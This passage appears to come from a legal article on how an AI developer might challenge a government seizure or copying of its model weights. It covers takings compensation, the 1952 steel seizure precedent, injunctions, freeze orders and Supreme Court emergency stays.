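
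Running the model on the developer's machines is harder to classify. Officials would be using the developer's computing capacity without consent, and if they used enough to displace paying customers, this would look like a temporary seizure of the machines. It would also resemble the steel seizure, in which the government directed the mills without moving them. A taking claim for the lost computing time seems plausible, though it would not necessarily cover the value of the model.

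Officials could also use the terminal for copying, by running a script that saves millions of unread answers for distillation. Under Kerr's distinction, saving an answer that an official has just read aids memory, while collecting unread answers in bulk adds to what the government holds and could be a seizure. No court seems to have considered that situation.

### Authority without a property injury

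Justice Black's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court decided the steel case on where the president's power came from, not on either amendment. He objected that Truman had done Congress's job of making law, because the order set out a presidential policy and directed officials to carry it out. Black wrote that Congress could authorise the taking of property, and that it could also regulate labour relations and fix wages. On that reasoning, the companies could have challenged an order that left them in full control of the mills and only told them what wages to pay.

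A developer ordered to hand over its weights could therefore argue that no law allows the president to give that order, whether or not copying is a seizure or a taking. It would still need to show an injury to bring the case in federal court. Having to surrender a valuable secret under threat of punishment would probably be enough, even if the secret is not property under the Fifth Amendment.

The contrary argument is that the steel case was about property. Black wrote repeatedly of the president taking "possession" of property, and the Court agreed to decide the case early partly because government operation would damage the businesses. If copying interferes with no property right, the government can say it only demanded information, as federal agencies do every day.

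If copying the weights is not a requisition, it matters much less that Congress let the requisition power expire. The government could instead cite its power to demand information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act and claim to be acting with Congress's approval.

This argument weakens the precedent more than it helps the president. The government would still have to show that a power to demand information covers the working model itself, and President Biden's order had only required reports. Otherwise, the government would again be claiming inherent power and would still have to answer Black's question about where that power came from.

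The property question is harder to avoid when there is no order to challenge. If agents quietly copied the weights from a cloud company's machines, the developer would have received no order or threat of a penalty, so it would have to explain how the copying itself injured it. The most natural explanation is that officials interfered with its property.

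## Whether money can make good the loss

Courts usually decline to prevent an injury if they expect money to repair it later. The practice comes from England, where courts of law awarded damages and a separate court of equity could order people to do things or to stop. The court of equity would act only if the claimant had no adequate remedy at law, which mostly meant that damages would not be enough. American federal judges now have both powers but still ask whether damages would be adequate, usually when deciding whether a harm is irreparable. Under the Second Circuit's *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009), the injury must also be imminent rather than speculative.

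In the steel case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated irreparable harm and the lack of an adequate remedy as nearly the same question, because the government's argument on both relied largely on the claim that the companies could collect full compensation afterwards. The government would make the same argument against a developer whose weights officials were about to copy. The developer could answer that the law might not let it collect, or that nobody could work out the right sum.

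### How the judges split in 1952

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Judge Holtzoff of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused a temporary restraining order partly because the companies' managers were "still in possession". The companies feared that Sawyer would replace the managers or take over labour relations, but Holtzoff said they could come back to court if that happened. Government lawyers had also conceded that the companies could sue for just compensation in the Court of Claims if the seizure was lawful. If it was unlawful, the lawyers conceded, the companies could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some wrongs by its employees. Holtzoff agreed, so in his view the companies would get their money either way.

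His reasoning would be a poor guide to cases about copied weights. A developer that keeps its original files remains in possession of them even after officials copy them. Permission to return to court if officials go further would help little, because they can finish copying in half an hour.

Judge Pine disagreed with Holtzoff in his own opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He found that the damage was irreparable and money inadequate, but he expressly declined to recite the supporting facts, so the finding offers little guidance for other kinds of property. His legal reasoning is more useful and, if correct, made the government's second concession worthless. He wrote that because no law authorised the seizure, the companies could not recover on the theory that the government had implicitly promised to pay. They also could not use the Tort Claims Act, which excludes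 claims over an employee's acts in carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one.

The appeals court sided with the government the next day. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co.* (1952), the five judges who voted to suspend Pine's injunction said that the companies might lose money, but that the government conceded it would have to compensate them. They thought the Supreme Court's *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) supported this. In that case, the government had taken over a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and the Court held that it had to pay. The two seizures look alike, but Pine had already pointed out that nobody in *Pewee* disputed that the seizure was legal.

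The Supreme Court left the disagreement unresolved. It said its earlier cases had "cast doubt" on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully, though it cited another case that pointed the other way. Since the damage would also be hard to measure, the Court saw no reason to put off deciding whether the seizure was constitutional. Doubt about whether the companies could collect was enough, so they did not have to prove that they never could.

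### When illegality defeats the claim to payment

The doubt about compensation went back to *Hooe v. United States* (1910). The Civil Service Commission rented a building in Washington, except for the basement, and then used the basement as well. Congress had limited how much the commission could spend on rent, starting at $4,000 a year, and the owners sued for another $9,000. The Supreme Court held that when an officer takes private property without authority from Congress, the taking "is not the act of the government". The Fifth Amendment requires compensation only from the government, so the owners had to ask Congress for the money. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general had taken a company's property when only the Secretary of War had the power to do so, and the Court similarly held that the government owed nothing for the period before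 the Secretary approved.

The rule protects Congress's control of public spending, since otherwise any official could commit public money by seizing property. But it also means that the more plainly unlawful a seizure is, the weaker the owner's claim to payment. To get an injunction, a developer would have to show that the president had no authority to take its weights. If it succeeded only after the weights had been copied, it would also have shown that the copying was not the government's act, so the Treasury would owe it nothing.

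The government has argued both sides of whether owners can recover money for an unlawful taking, depending on which helped its case. In 1952 it told the Supreme Court that the companies could recover in full even if the seizure was unlawful. In a recent case about evictions, it argued the opposite.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention temporarily banned most evictions for unpaid rent. The government defended the ban in court for months as within the agency's powers. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect, saying that the landlords who had challenged it were "virtually certain to succeed". Other landlords sued for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government argued that it owed them nothing because the ban had been unauthorised. The court agreed and dismissed their case.

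In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), two of three Federal Circuit judges reversed that decision and held that "authorized" does not mean "lawful" here. The government will normally have to pay if its officials acted within the ordinary scope of their duties, for example by carrying out an act of Congress in good faith, even if they misread it. It normally won't have to pay if they went outside those duties, or acted against an explicit prohibition or another positive sign of what Congress intended. The majority put *Hooe* in the second group because Congress had capped the rent.

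*Darby* has survived so far. In its order of June 2025, the full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three of ten judges dissenting. Judge Timothy Dyk quoted eight Supreme Court opinions, dating from 1903 to 1974, which he read as requiring actual authority. Judge Raymond Chen thought *Darby* was right but called Dyk's reading reasonable and asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. The Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) asked for until 3 November of that year to seek review, but the government let the date pass, so the question has not reached the Court. That left the claims court to work out what each landlord should get, according to Poist's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (2025), an article from a landlords' association that had backed the suit.

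How far *Darby* would help a developer depends on the legal authority the president claimed. Suppose officials took the weights under the Defense Production Act, on the theory that files are "materials" they can allocate, and a court later disagreed. That mistake would look much like the CDC's, and the developer would have a fairly good answer to the claim that the copying was unauthorised. *Darby* would help less if the president had relied on inherent power, because the president would not have been carrying out an act of Congress. The government could also point to Congress's decision to let the requisition power lapse, the same decision the developer would have relied on when it asked for the injunction.

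Several of the older cases that the *Darby* majority distinguished had that feature. In one, the owner could not recover for the planned expansion of a military base because Congress had twice rejected it. The steel companies might also have been denied recovery, since in 1947 Congress had voted against allowing emergency seizures in labour disputes. *Darby* mostly removes this bar to recovery when officials make an honest mistake about a statute, but probably leaves it in place for a seizure like Truman's.

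*Darby* could even work against a developer that wants the copying stopped. In 1952 uncertainty about payment was one of the Court's reasons for acting early, and a government lawyer can now cite *Darby* to argue that the uncertainty has gone. The developer would reply that it remains for seizures based on inherent power. A judge might then ask the lawyer whether the government would pay if it lost. Even a yes might not settle the matter, because if an officer cannot commit the Treasury without Congress, the officer's lawyer probably cannot either.

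Other kinds of claim offer little further compensation. Besides the exception Pine relied on, the Tort Claims Act has an exception for discretionary decisions of public policy. Dyk thought this exception would clearly have blocked a tort claim over the eviction ban, and the government would surely raise it to defend an order to take weights for national defense. An older remedy is to sue the officials personally. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), which Dyk discusses, an English court held that the king's messengers could be liable for entering a man's home and taking his belongings without lawful authority. But Congress has since given federal employees immunity from personal tort liability for acts within the scope of their employment.

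A separate statute governs copyright claims against the government. Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026) reports a June ruling that a computer scientist could sue the government for copyright infringement only under that statute, not as a taking. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all, because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. A trade-secret claim modelled on *Monsanto*, the pesticide-data case, would be a takings claim, so the developer would again have to argue about authorisation.

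### Putting a price on the copy

If a developer overcame these obstacles, a court would still have to choose a sum, and *Pewee* is little help. The coal company lost $36,128.96 while the government ran its mine. It received $2,241.26, about 6%, which was the part the trial court traced to government operation, mainly a wage increase. Justice Black, writing for four members of the Supreme Court, reasoned that whoever runs a business should bear the losses of running it. That principle would give the developer nothing, because officials who run copied weights on their own machines pay their own bills. Black described valuing the use of the mine as a business as a difficult problem, but he did not have to do it because the company had not asked for that.

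The Court had addressed that problem two years earlier, in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha and used it for more than three years to do its personnel's laundry. The owners had no other plant, so they stopped serving their customers. A jury awarded them $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage to the plant and machinery beyond ordinary wear. They received nothing for their "trade routes", the Court's term for the customer lists they had built up and the likelihood that those customers would keep coming.

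The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government also had to pay for the temporary use of the trade routes, if the owners could show what it was worth. They could offer evidence of past earnings or of what they had spent to win customers. So a developer can be entitled to payment for something intangible. But the Court said that the owner of an intangible must prove by solid evidence that a buyer would pay for it, and otherwise gets nothing. The owner of a building does not run that risk, because courts assume buildings are worth something.

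The laundry won largely because it could not carry on its business elsewhere. The Court explained that when the government takes only a firm's premises and the firm can move, the firm keeps its customers' goodwill and receives nothing for it. A developer that still has its weights does not even have to move. The majority asked what the owner had lost, while the four dissenters objected to making the government pay for more than it got. The dissenters' approach might suit the owner of a copied model better, because the government gets a great deal and the owner's loss is hard to identify.

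A hypothetical case shows how far apart the possible answers are. A developer has spent $1 billion on a model's final training run and another $4 billion on the research behind it. It would charge the government $200 million a year for ordinary access, and investors value the whole company at $400 billion. Officials copy the weights and keep them secret. These dollar figures are invented. Closed developers sell the use of their models rather than the files, so the weights have no market price. The example also assumes that the copy is worth paying for only until open models catch up, which Mozilla estimates takes 134 days.

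| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to retrain, final run only | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost to retrain, including research | $1 billion + $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Licence fee until open models catch up | $200 million × 134/365 | $73 million |
| Loss of company value, if investors mark it down by 5% | $400 billion × 5% | $20 billion |

The largest answer is about 270 times the smallest. Other invented figures would change the ratio, but they would have to be very different to bring the answers close together. The licence fee would have to reach about $2.7 billion a year to match even the lower retraining figure. A fall in the company's value equal to the licence fee would be about 0.02%, far too small to detect in a valuation.

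The cost of retraining is the easiest to document because the developer has the invoices. But the developer does not need to retrain the model. The figure measures what the government saved, and the Court in *Kimball* rejected the taker's gain as a measure of compensation. The Court did allow other evidence of value for property that is rarely sold, so the invoices might still be admitted as a rough indication of what a buyer would pay.

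A fall in the company's value is closer to what the developer fears, but it would be very hard to prove, because an AI company's value can change for many reasons at once and investors might ignore the copying. The laundry's owners had asked for a similar measure, the difference between the property's market value when the Army arrived and when it left. The Court refused, partly because owners would often get nothing if market values didn't fall. But it also relied on the fact that everyone knew the Army's use was temporary, which would not be true if officials kept a copy permanently.

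A court following *Kimball* would probably start with the licence fee, because the Court valued the use of the laundry's plant at the rent the owners could probably have obtained. That fee, $200 million, is the lowest figure in the example, and it is the wrong measure because it covers only access through the developer's own systems, on the developer's terms. The officials have the files themselves and can do as they like with them. A developer might want ten times as much for that, or might refuse at any price.

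Money can still be a useful remedy when a loss is this hard to value. Courts value unusual businesses when they have to, and *Kimball* admits that the result is a guess. But a judge who knows that the eventual award could be $73 million or $20 billion has little reason to be confident that it will match the loss.

### If officials keep the weights secret

The government's best answer is the subway-brake case. Faiveley owned the design of an air brake used on New York's subway trains, and its rival Wabtec had made the brake under a licence that ended in 2005. Wabtec then developed its own version, with help from an employee who had worked with the original drawings, and won a contract to supply the city. A trial judge found that Wabtec had probably misappropriated trade secrets. He barred it from disclosing them and from making new contracts to sell the brake until arbitrators decided the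 dispute.

The Second Circuit agreed that Wabtec had probably misappropriated the secrets, but it threw out the injunction. Some trial courts had been presuming irreparable harm in every such case, reasoning that a lost secret is lost forever. The Second Circuit said this presumption might be justified if the defendant was likely to spread the secret or otherwise ruin its value. A defendant that only wants to profit from a secret often has as much reason as the owner to protect it, and damages will often make up for the owner's lost sales.

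According to Seyfarth's *Second Circuit Largely Affirms $18.1 Million Trade Secrets Misappropriation Verdict* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld $15 million of a jury's award to a Faiveley company, almost four years after it vacated the injunction. Levinson complained in *License to Steal?* that the 2009 decision to vacate had in effect given the likely wrongdoer a compulsory licence.

A defense department could make a stronger version of Wabtec's argument. It would want to keep the weights from foreign governments, would presumably classify them, and does not compete for the developer's customers. The developer's commercial loss might be only one customer's fees, which a court could reasonably estimate from the price of an earlier contract. If that were the only harm, and the government were certain to pay, it would be difficult to call money inadequate.

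But *Faiveley* assumes a defendant that the owner can sue for damages, and a developer might not be able to recover from the government at all. A licence fee also does not cover some harms. The clearest is a leak, because the Second Circuit itself treated the spread of a secret as potentially irreparable. Each additional place that holds the weights gives thieves another target and adds people with access who might be careless or dishonest. If the files became public, the developer could not make them secret again, and it might be unable to prove that they came from the government's copy rather than its own.

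The developer would still need evidence that a leak was likely. In *Faiveley*, the trial judge thought new contracts would make disclosure too likely, but the Second Circuit called this speculation because nothing in the record supported it. The developer would want to know which officials and contractors could access the weights and how well the agency protected them. The government would have most of that information and might refuse to release it.

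A developer may also object to how officials use the model, as Anthropic did to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Compensation law gives that objection no value. *Kimball* excludes an owner's "idiosyncratic attachment" to property and treats its loss as part of the burden of citizenship, because the government can condemn anyone's property for the common good. A government lawyer could conclude that the objection should not count as irreparable harm either. But *Kimball* was about a lawful taking. If the president had no authority, the developer was entitled to refuse, and paying it the market price for a deal it would have refused does not restore that choice. (Some judges would probably be slow to accept this from a company that sells the same model to thousands of other customers.)

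Losing control over safety restrictions is harder to fit into the test. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user and fix a fault for everyone at once. It cannot do any of this with a copy on government machines, and officials could train the built-in restrictions out of that copy. Other people would bear much of the danger, and paying the developer would not help them. But a court asks mainly about harm to the party seeking the injunction, and it may regard a possible accident as speculative. The developer would do better to stress its own loss of control, which is certain from the moment officials have a working copy.

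## Court orders that can stop copying while a case is pending

A developer that expects officials to copy its weights would go through the same stages as the steel companies in 1952, though it would badly want to finish the first before the officials arrived. It would also have to choose which order to request. The order the steel companies wanted most removed the government from the mills but lasted less than a day, while a narrower order lasted until the Supreme Court decided the case.

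### From complaint to injunction

The developer's lawyers start by filing a complaint that names the defendants, describes what they have done or are about to do, and asks for relief. They would sue the officials responsible, perhaps the Secretary of Defense and whoever was directing the copying, but not the president. When the government argued in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that courts cannot control a president, Pine (1952) answered that the companies had sued Sawyer, not the president, and that a court can enjoin an officer who acts without authority.

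Along with its complaint, the developer would file a request for a temporary restraining order and sworn statements supporting it. The federal rules let a judge grant the order without first hearing from the government if those statements show that the harm would occur before the government could respond. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. It binds the officials, their staff and anyone working with them, but only if they know about it, so the developer would need to tell contractors and cloud companies immediately.

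The judge then holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction. Under the test that Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, set out for the Supreme Court, the developer would have to show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardships is in its favour;
4. the injunction is in the public interest.

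In *Winter*, environmental groups sought to protect whales by restricting the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California. The lower courts had granted an injunction because irreparable harm was possible, but Roberts held that it had to be likely. The groups lost mainly on the last two parts of the test, however. Senior officers had sworn that crews needed realistic practice at finding enemy submarines, and Roberts wrote that courts must defer to the professional judgment of military authorities about the importance of a military interest. He added that such interests do not always win, though he did not find this case close.

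The government, like the developer, can claim irreparable harm. In the steel seizure case, the D.C. Circuit relied on the government's sworn statements when it suspended Judge Pine's injunction. It quoted an earlier ruling that a court may withhold an injunction when no bond could compensate for the harm to the public. A developer would face the same kind of sworn statements.

A developer may still be able to get an order against copying under *Winter*. The groups in that case complained that the Navy had not written an environmental study, and Roberts saw no good reason to stop the training while it wrote one. A developer would claim that officials have no right to the weights at all, and an order against copying closely fits that claim. The Navy also challenged only two of the trial judge's six restrictions in *Winter*, and the other four survived. A developer therefore has good reason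 to ask for separate terms instead of one broad prohibition, because an appeals court can then strike out one term and keep the rest.

If the developer wins its injunction, the government will appeal and ask for a stay. The Supreme Court set out the test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reprints. A court considers whether the party seeking the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to succeed, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the others involved, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. The government therefore has to make the strong showing, and the developer's harm falls under the third factor, which carries less weight.

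Nken was a Cameroonian trying to delay his deportation until a court had ruled on it. Roberts, again writing for the Court, said that deportation is a serious burden but not automatically an irreparable one, because someone who wins after being deported can return and regain their earlier immigration status. A government lawyer could make the same argument about weights by promising that officials would delete every copy if the government lost. How far a court could rely on that promise would depend on whether anyone could verify the deletion.

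### The condition of 3 May 1952

At the hearing before Judge Pine, U.S. Steel said it would settle for an order keeping the terms of employment as they were, while the other steel companies asked him to stop Sawyer from acting under Truman's order at all.

Pine gave the others what they wanted but refused U.S. Steel's request because of its "stultifying implications." He had concluded that the whole seizure was illegal and did not see how he could issue an order that assumed it might be valid. He also thought a preliminary injunction should preserve the situation that existed before the wrongful act, when Sawyer had no control over the mills. He offered U.S. Steel the full injunction if it went back to its original request.

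The next day the D.C. Circuit suspended the injunctions. On 1 May the companies asked for conditions on the suspension, and the court refused, with the same four judges dissenting. For three days, no court order prevented Sawyer from raising wages.

The Supreme Court closed that gap on 3 May with a short order in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). It left the government in possession but ordered Sawyer to "take no action to change any term or condition of employment" unless the companies and the union both agreed. U.S. Steel had asked Pine for much the same order. Justices Burton and Frankfurter would have preferred to let the Court of Appeals hear the case first, but they joined the order in full.

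The Court did not explain why it let the government keep the mills while barring it from raising wages, but the reason seems fairly clear. Sawyer could stop directing the mills in a day, as he did in June. A wage rise would have been much harder to reverse, because no employer can easily cut the pay of several hundred thousand people who have just had an increase.

The order also weakens Pine's objection. The same Court held the seizure unlawful a month later, so the justices had evidently not committed themselves to anything by leaving Sawyer in place for the time being. U.S. Steel's mistake was to offer the narrow order instead of the full one. A developer would do better to ask the judge to remove the weights from government hands, and to request a narrower order only as a fallback.

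One weakness of the precedent is that the condition was not neutral. The steelworkers had already worked for more than 100 days at their old wages since their contract ran out, and the Court kept them at those wages for another month. If a court freezes the use of a seized model, it will harm whoever needed the model for the emergency the government describes, if there is one.

The 1952 condition was also easy to monitor, because Sawyer could not have raised wages without the workers seeing it in their pay. Officials can copy a file without anyone outside the room knowing, so an order about weights needs ways of detecting a breach that the Court did not have to consider.

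### A freeze order for weights

The equivalent for weights is a freeze order, which is interim relief that forbids copying, using or otherwise changing them but leaves custody where it is. It goes further than the 1952 condition because it forbids use. Sawyer could keep making steel without gaining much that he could not return, but officials who run a model learn from it and can save its outputs to train another one.

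No court has issued such an order for model weights. A reasonable draft would contain these terms:

| Term | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No further copies or transfers, including automatic backups | The weights' secrecy, by limiting the places they could leak from | Copies made before the order |
| No running the model, training it further or distilling it | The developer's lead, and the safety restrictions built into the model | Earlier derived models and saved answers, and what staff already know |
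| Access logs, sent immediately to someone outside the agency | The chance of discovering a breach | Machines that nobody has disclosed |
| A sworn list, within two days, of every copy and everyone with access | The other terms, which depend on knowing where the files are | Anything the person signing does not know |
| One sealed copy with a neutral custodian, and no working copies elsewhere | The evidence, and the government's ability to resume if it wins | Copies that officials never hand over |

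Each machine needs to send its log entries outside the agency as it writes them, because an administrator who can copy the weights can often edit the record of the copying. Even good logs only cover the machines that produce them, so if someone copies the weights to a drive and takes it to an unlisted computer, the logs will show the first copy but no later ones.

Sealing a copy is technically simple. An expert records the file's checksum and encrypts the file. A custodian keeps the encrypted drive and the judge keeps the key, so neither can run the model alone. Officials then wipe their working copies, and if the government wins the case, the judge releases the key. The custodian might be a special master, someone a judge appoints to handle a technical or time-consuming task, and would presumably need a security clearance.

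The judge may well question why the government should keep even a sealed copy. The developer still has the original, so if officials deleted every copy today and won next month, they could have the weights back in about half an hour. Deletion would therefore deprive the government of the weights only until judgment. This is probably the developer's best argument on the balance of hardships. The steel companies had no similar argument in 1952, because putting Sawyer out of the mills meant that the government could not keep them running through a strike.

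For this to work, the order also has to require the developer to keep its own weights intact and within the court's reach, and to hand them over if it loses. The sealed copy protects the government if the developer disobeys. It also preserves evidence of what officials had and whether they had changed it, which an order for immediate deletion would destroy.

If the government really needs the model this week to find an attacker in its networks, getting it back next month would be too late. The developer could reduce the harm from the delay by offering ordinary access on its own machines during the case. That would not help much if the dispute was about a use the developer refused to allow, as it was between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

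A cautious judge might therefore prefer a weaker order that let officials run the model on listed machines for stated purposes but barred them from copying it, training it or saving its answers in bulk. That is closer to what the Supreme Court did in 1952 and would be easier to defend on appeal. It would also let officials keep acquiring know-how until the case ended.

### How officials have treated orders about data

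Several times since 2025, judges have had to decide what the government may do with sensitive data while a case is pending. None of the data was a model, and the government already held most of it when the dispute began. But the cases give some idea of how fast a court can act and how far it can rely on what officials tell it.

The quickest order came in *New York v. Trump*. On Friday 7 February 2025, nineteen states sued to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, out of Treasury payment systems that hold the bank details of millions of people. Early the next morning, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan issued a temporary restraining order. He denied political appointees and staff from outside the Treasury access to the records, and ordered any of them who had had access since 20 January to destroy whatever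 they had downloaded. Three days later Judge Jeannette Vargas, who had taken over the case, narrowed the order so that it did not bar the Treasury Secretary. She replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 21 February.

The government seems largely to have complied with the ban on access, and it later asked Vargas for permission to give a particular DOGE employee access. But the order came too late to protect some of the data. In March the Treasury told the court that a DOGE staff member, who had resigned the day before the states sued, had emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet containing personal information to two officials at another agency without approval.

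The Social Security case went worse for the plaintiffs. Unions and a retirees' group sued on 21 February 2025 to stop the agency's DOGE team from using records that cover almost everyone in the country. Nearly four weeks later, on 20 March, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland granted a temporary restraining order. She told the team to stop using personal data and to delete any data it had obtained that identified people. She issued a preliminary injunction on 17 April. The appeals court declined to suspend the injunction, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June, over the objection of three justices, and the team regained access.

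In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told Hollander. It disclosed that in March 2025, before the restraining order, members of the team had shared data through the servers of Cloudflare, an outside company the agency had not approved for that use. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the servers. The department also disclosed that, contrary to its earlier statements, some access to personal data had continued after the restraining order. These corrections came ten months after the data was shared, and the injunction had been suspended for seven of those months.

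A sworn list of copies is only as reliable as the knowledge of the official who signs it, and here the agency did not know where its own data had gone. That should worry a developer more than open defiance would. Weights are easier to track in one respect, which is their size. A spreadsheet fits in an email, but a two-terabyte file takes up noticeable space, and sending it over a network causes a large spike in traffic that somebody can find if the traffic is recorded and they look. A small model distilled from the original would be easier to hide.

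The third dispute produced something very close to a freeze order. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents investigating a leak searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, two laptops and other devices. She and the newspaper went to court a week later. The same day, Magistrate Judge William Porter told the government to preserve the devices and their contents, but not to review any of it until he ruled. The FBI paused its work. On 24 February, Porter refused to return the devices. He also refused to let a government team sort through them and said the court would do it instead.

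Porter's order left the property with the government but took away its freedom to use it, and eventually put a neutral party between the two sides. The government appears to have obeyed it. But the agents had taken only a few physical objects, which they could leave in an evidence room, and they had acted under a warrant, with a judge supervising them from the start. Officials who had loaded a model onto several data centres under a presidential order would have much more to stop, and might not accept that a magistrate judge had the authority to stop them.

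### Getting an order before the copying starts

None of these orders would have prevented a first copy of a model. Judge Engelmayer acted overnight, which is about as fast as a trial court ever moves, but officials could have copied the weights many times while he read the papers. In 1952, the steel companies' lawyers reached a judge's house in half an hour, and even that would have been a few minutes too late.

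A developer with some warning is in a better position. Its best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025). The government was holding Venezuelans in Texas whom it accused of belonging to a gang, and it planned to deport them under the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime statute. On 17 April 2025 a trial judge refused a temporary restraining order. The detainees said officials told them hours later that they would leave "tonight or tomorrow".

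Their lawyers filed an emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. Texas time on 18 April. At 12:48 p.m. they asked for a ruling by 1:30, and at 3:02 p.m. they appealed, treating the judge's silence as a refusal. They also went to the Supreme Court, which at 11:52 that night ordered the government not to remove anyone in the group. The Court relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders to protect their power to decide a case.

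In its opinion of 16 May, the Court agreed that the judge's inaction had amounted to a refusal. The appeals court had complained that the lawyers gave the judge only 42 minutes to act, but the Court counted 14 hours and 28 minutes from the first motion. It said it was not deciding whether the deportations were lawful. Justice Kavanaugh explained that the injunction made sure judges could answer that question before the detainees were deported.

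In *Nken*, the Court treated deportation during an appeal as tolerable because it thought that a deported person who won could normally return. In the later case, the justices stopped deportation in the middle of the night, after the government had told another court that it could not bring back a man it had sent to a prison in El Salvador by mistake. A developer would argue that copying is closer to the later case because it cannot be reversed either.

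The comparison has limits. Men in a foreign prison are beyond an American court's reach, whereas officials with a copy of a model are still in the United States and a judge can still give them orders. Their liberty also matters more than a company's secrets. And the evidence was thin at the time, which was one reason why Justices Alito and Thomas dissented. Alito thought that the trial judge had acted quite properly by waiting for the government's response. (Evidence that reached the Court later suggested that officials had in fact driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and then taken them back.)

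The Court acted quickly, but 23 hours and 18 minutes still passed between the first motion and the order, more than fifty times as long as it takes to copy a two-terabyte model over an ordinary fast connection. *A. A. R. P.* therefore helps only a developer that has advance warning. Hegseth threatened Anthropic on a Tuesday and set a Friday deadline, which would have left enough time to file. A judge might consider a threat alone speculative, but the developer could then ask for a narrower order, such as one requiring officials to give three days' notice before they take or copy any weights. That would burden the government very little unless it had reason to think the developer would hide or destroy the weights.

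A developer with no warning still has reason to go to court, because stopping officials from using a copy can be nearly as valuable as stopping them from making it. If a seized model's advantage declines in a straight line, as assumed earlier, the government would have enjoyed about 1.5% of the total advantage before a freeze on use that took effect one day after the seizure. It would have enjoyed about 29% after 21 days, when Pine ruled, and 65% by the time of the Supreme Court's ruling. These figures exclude the risk of a leak, which lasts as long as the copy exists, and depend on officials obeying the order.

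### What a stay would do

Even a fast, well-drafted freeze order might not last, because the government would ask higher courts to suspend it. Since January 2025, the Supreme Court has usually granted such requests from the government.

The Trump administration filed its 41st emergency application with the Supreme Court on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations filed a combined eight in sixteen years. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 orders in cases related to the Trump administration between January 2025 and January 2026, and 21 of them (78%) favored the administration. *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*, published in March 2026 by the Brennan Center,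 a legal institute critical of these rulings, put the figure at 80%.

Applicants in general succeed much less often. In the term that ended in October 2026, the full Court ruled on 133 emergency applications from all parties and granted 21, or about 16% (Vladeck, 2026, *Closing the Book on OT2025*).

The administration's win rate probably overstates its chances in a case about weights. Bloomberg Law left out cases in which the justices put off a decision, including one about the firing of Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, even though the delay left the administration's loss in place. Counting that case and a similar one about the head of the Copyright Office as defeats would lower the rate from 78% to 72%. The government also chooses its cases. Epps (2026), in *The Solicitor General's Utility Function*, relays the argument that it appeals only some of its losses. But it would presumably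 take a case about a seized frontier model to the Supreme Court even if its case was weak.

The Court often does not explain the stays it grants, so they are also hard to learn from. The formal test is still the one in *Nken*, but the Volokh Conspiracy remarked in October 2025 that the lack of explanation made it hard to say how the justices were deciding such cases. Vladeck thought the Court had recently become more willing to give reasons, but it gave none when it granted another important stay on 29 September 2026, in a case about deporting people to countries other than their own.

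A temporary stay can settle a dispute permanently if something irreversible happens while it is in force. In September 2025, a trial judge ordered the government to commit foreign aid money, including $4 billion that the president wanted to cancel, before it expired at the end of the month. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 26 September, four days before the deadline. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* notes that this effectively let the administration carry out the cancellation. A stay of a freeze order could have the same result within an hour if officials used that time to copy the weights or send them to other agencies.

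Appeals courts also grant very short suspensions, often called administrative stays, to give themselves time to read the papers. These do little harm with most kinds of property, but with weights a short stay could defeat the purpose of the injunction before any judge had applied the *Nken* test. A developer would therefore need to ask every court, at every stage, to leave the ban on further copying in force even if it suspended everything else, and could cite the order of 3 May 1952 in support. The steel companies had to wait two days between the D.C. Circuit's refusal to impose conditions and the Supreme Court's decision to do so. Sawyer did not raise wages in that time, but officials who had a copy of the weights could make more copies in much less than two days.

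## Whether copying or returning the weights makes a case moot

Suppose a freeze order comes too late, or a higher court suspends it, and officials copy the weights. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the whole case as moot, but it would probably lose. A case is moot only if a court can no longer give the winner "any effectual relief", and an order that helps a little is enough. The case could therefore continue even if officials had made five copies and the judge could be sure of getting rid of only four, though the developer's remedy would be weak.

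But a dispute has to remain live through every appeal, so the government can end a case by giving the owner everything it asked for, even just before a ruling. This is much easier when the government can return the property completely.

### Property the government gave back

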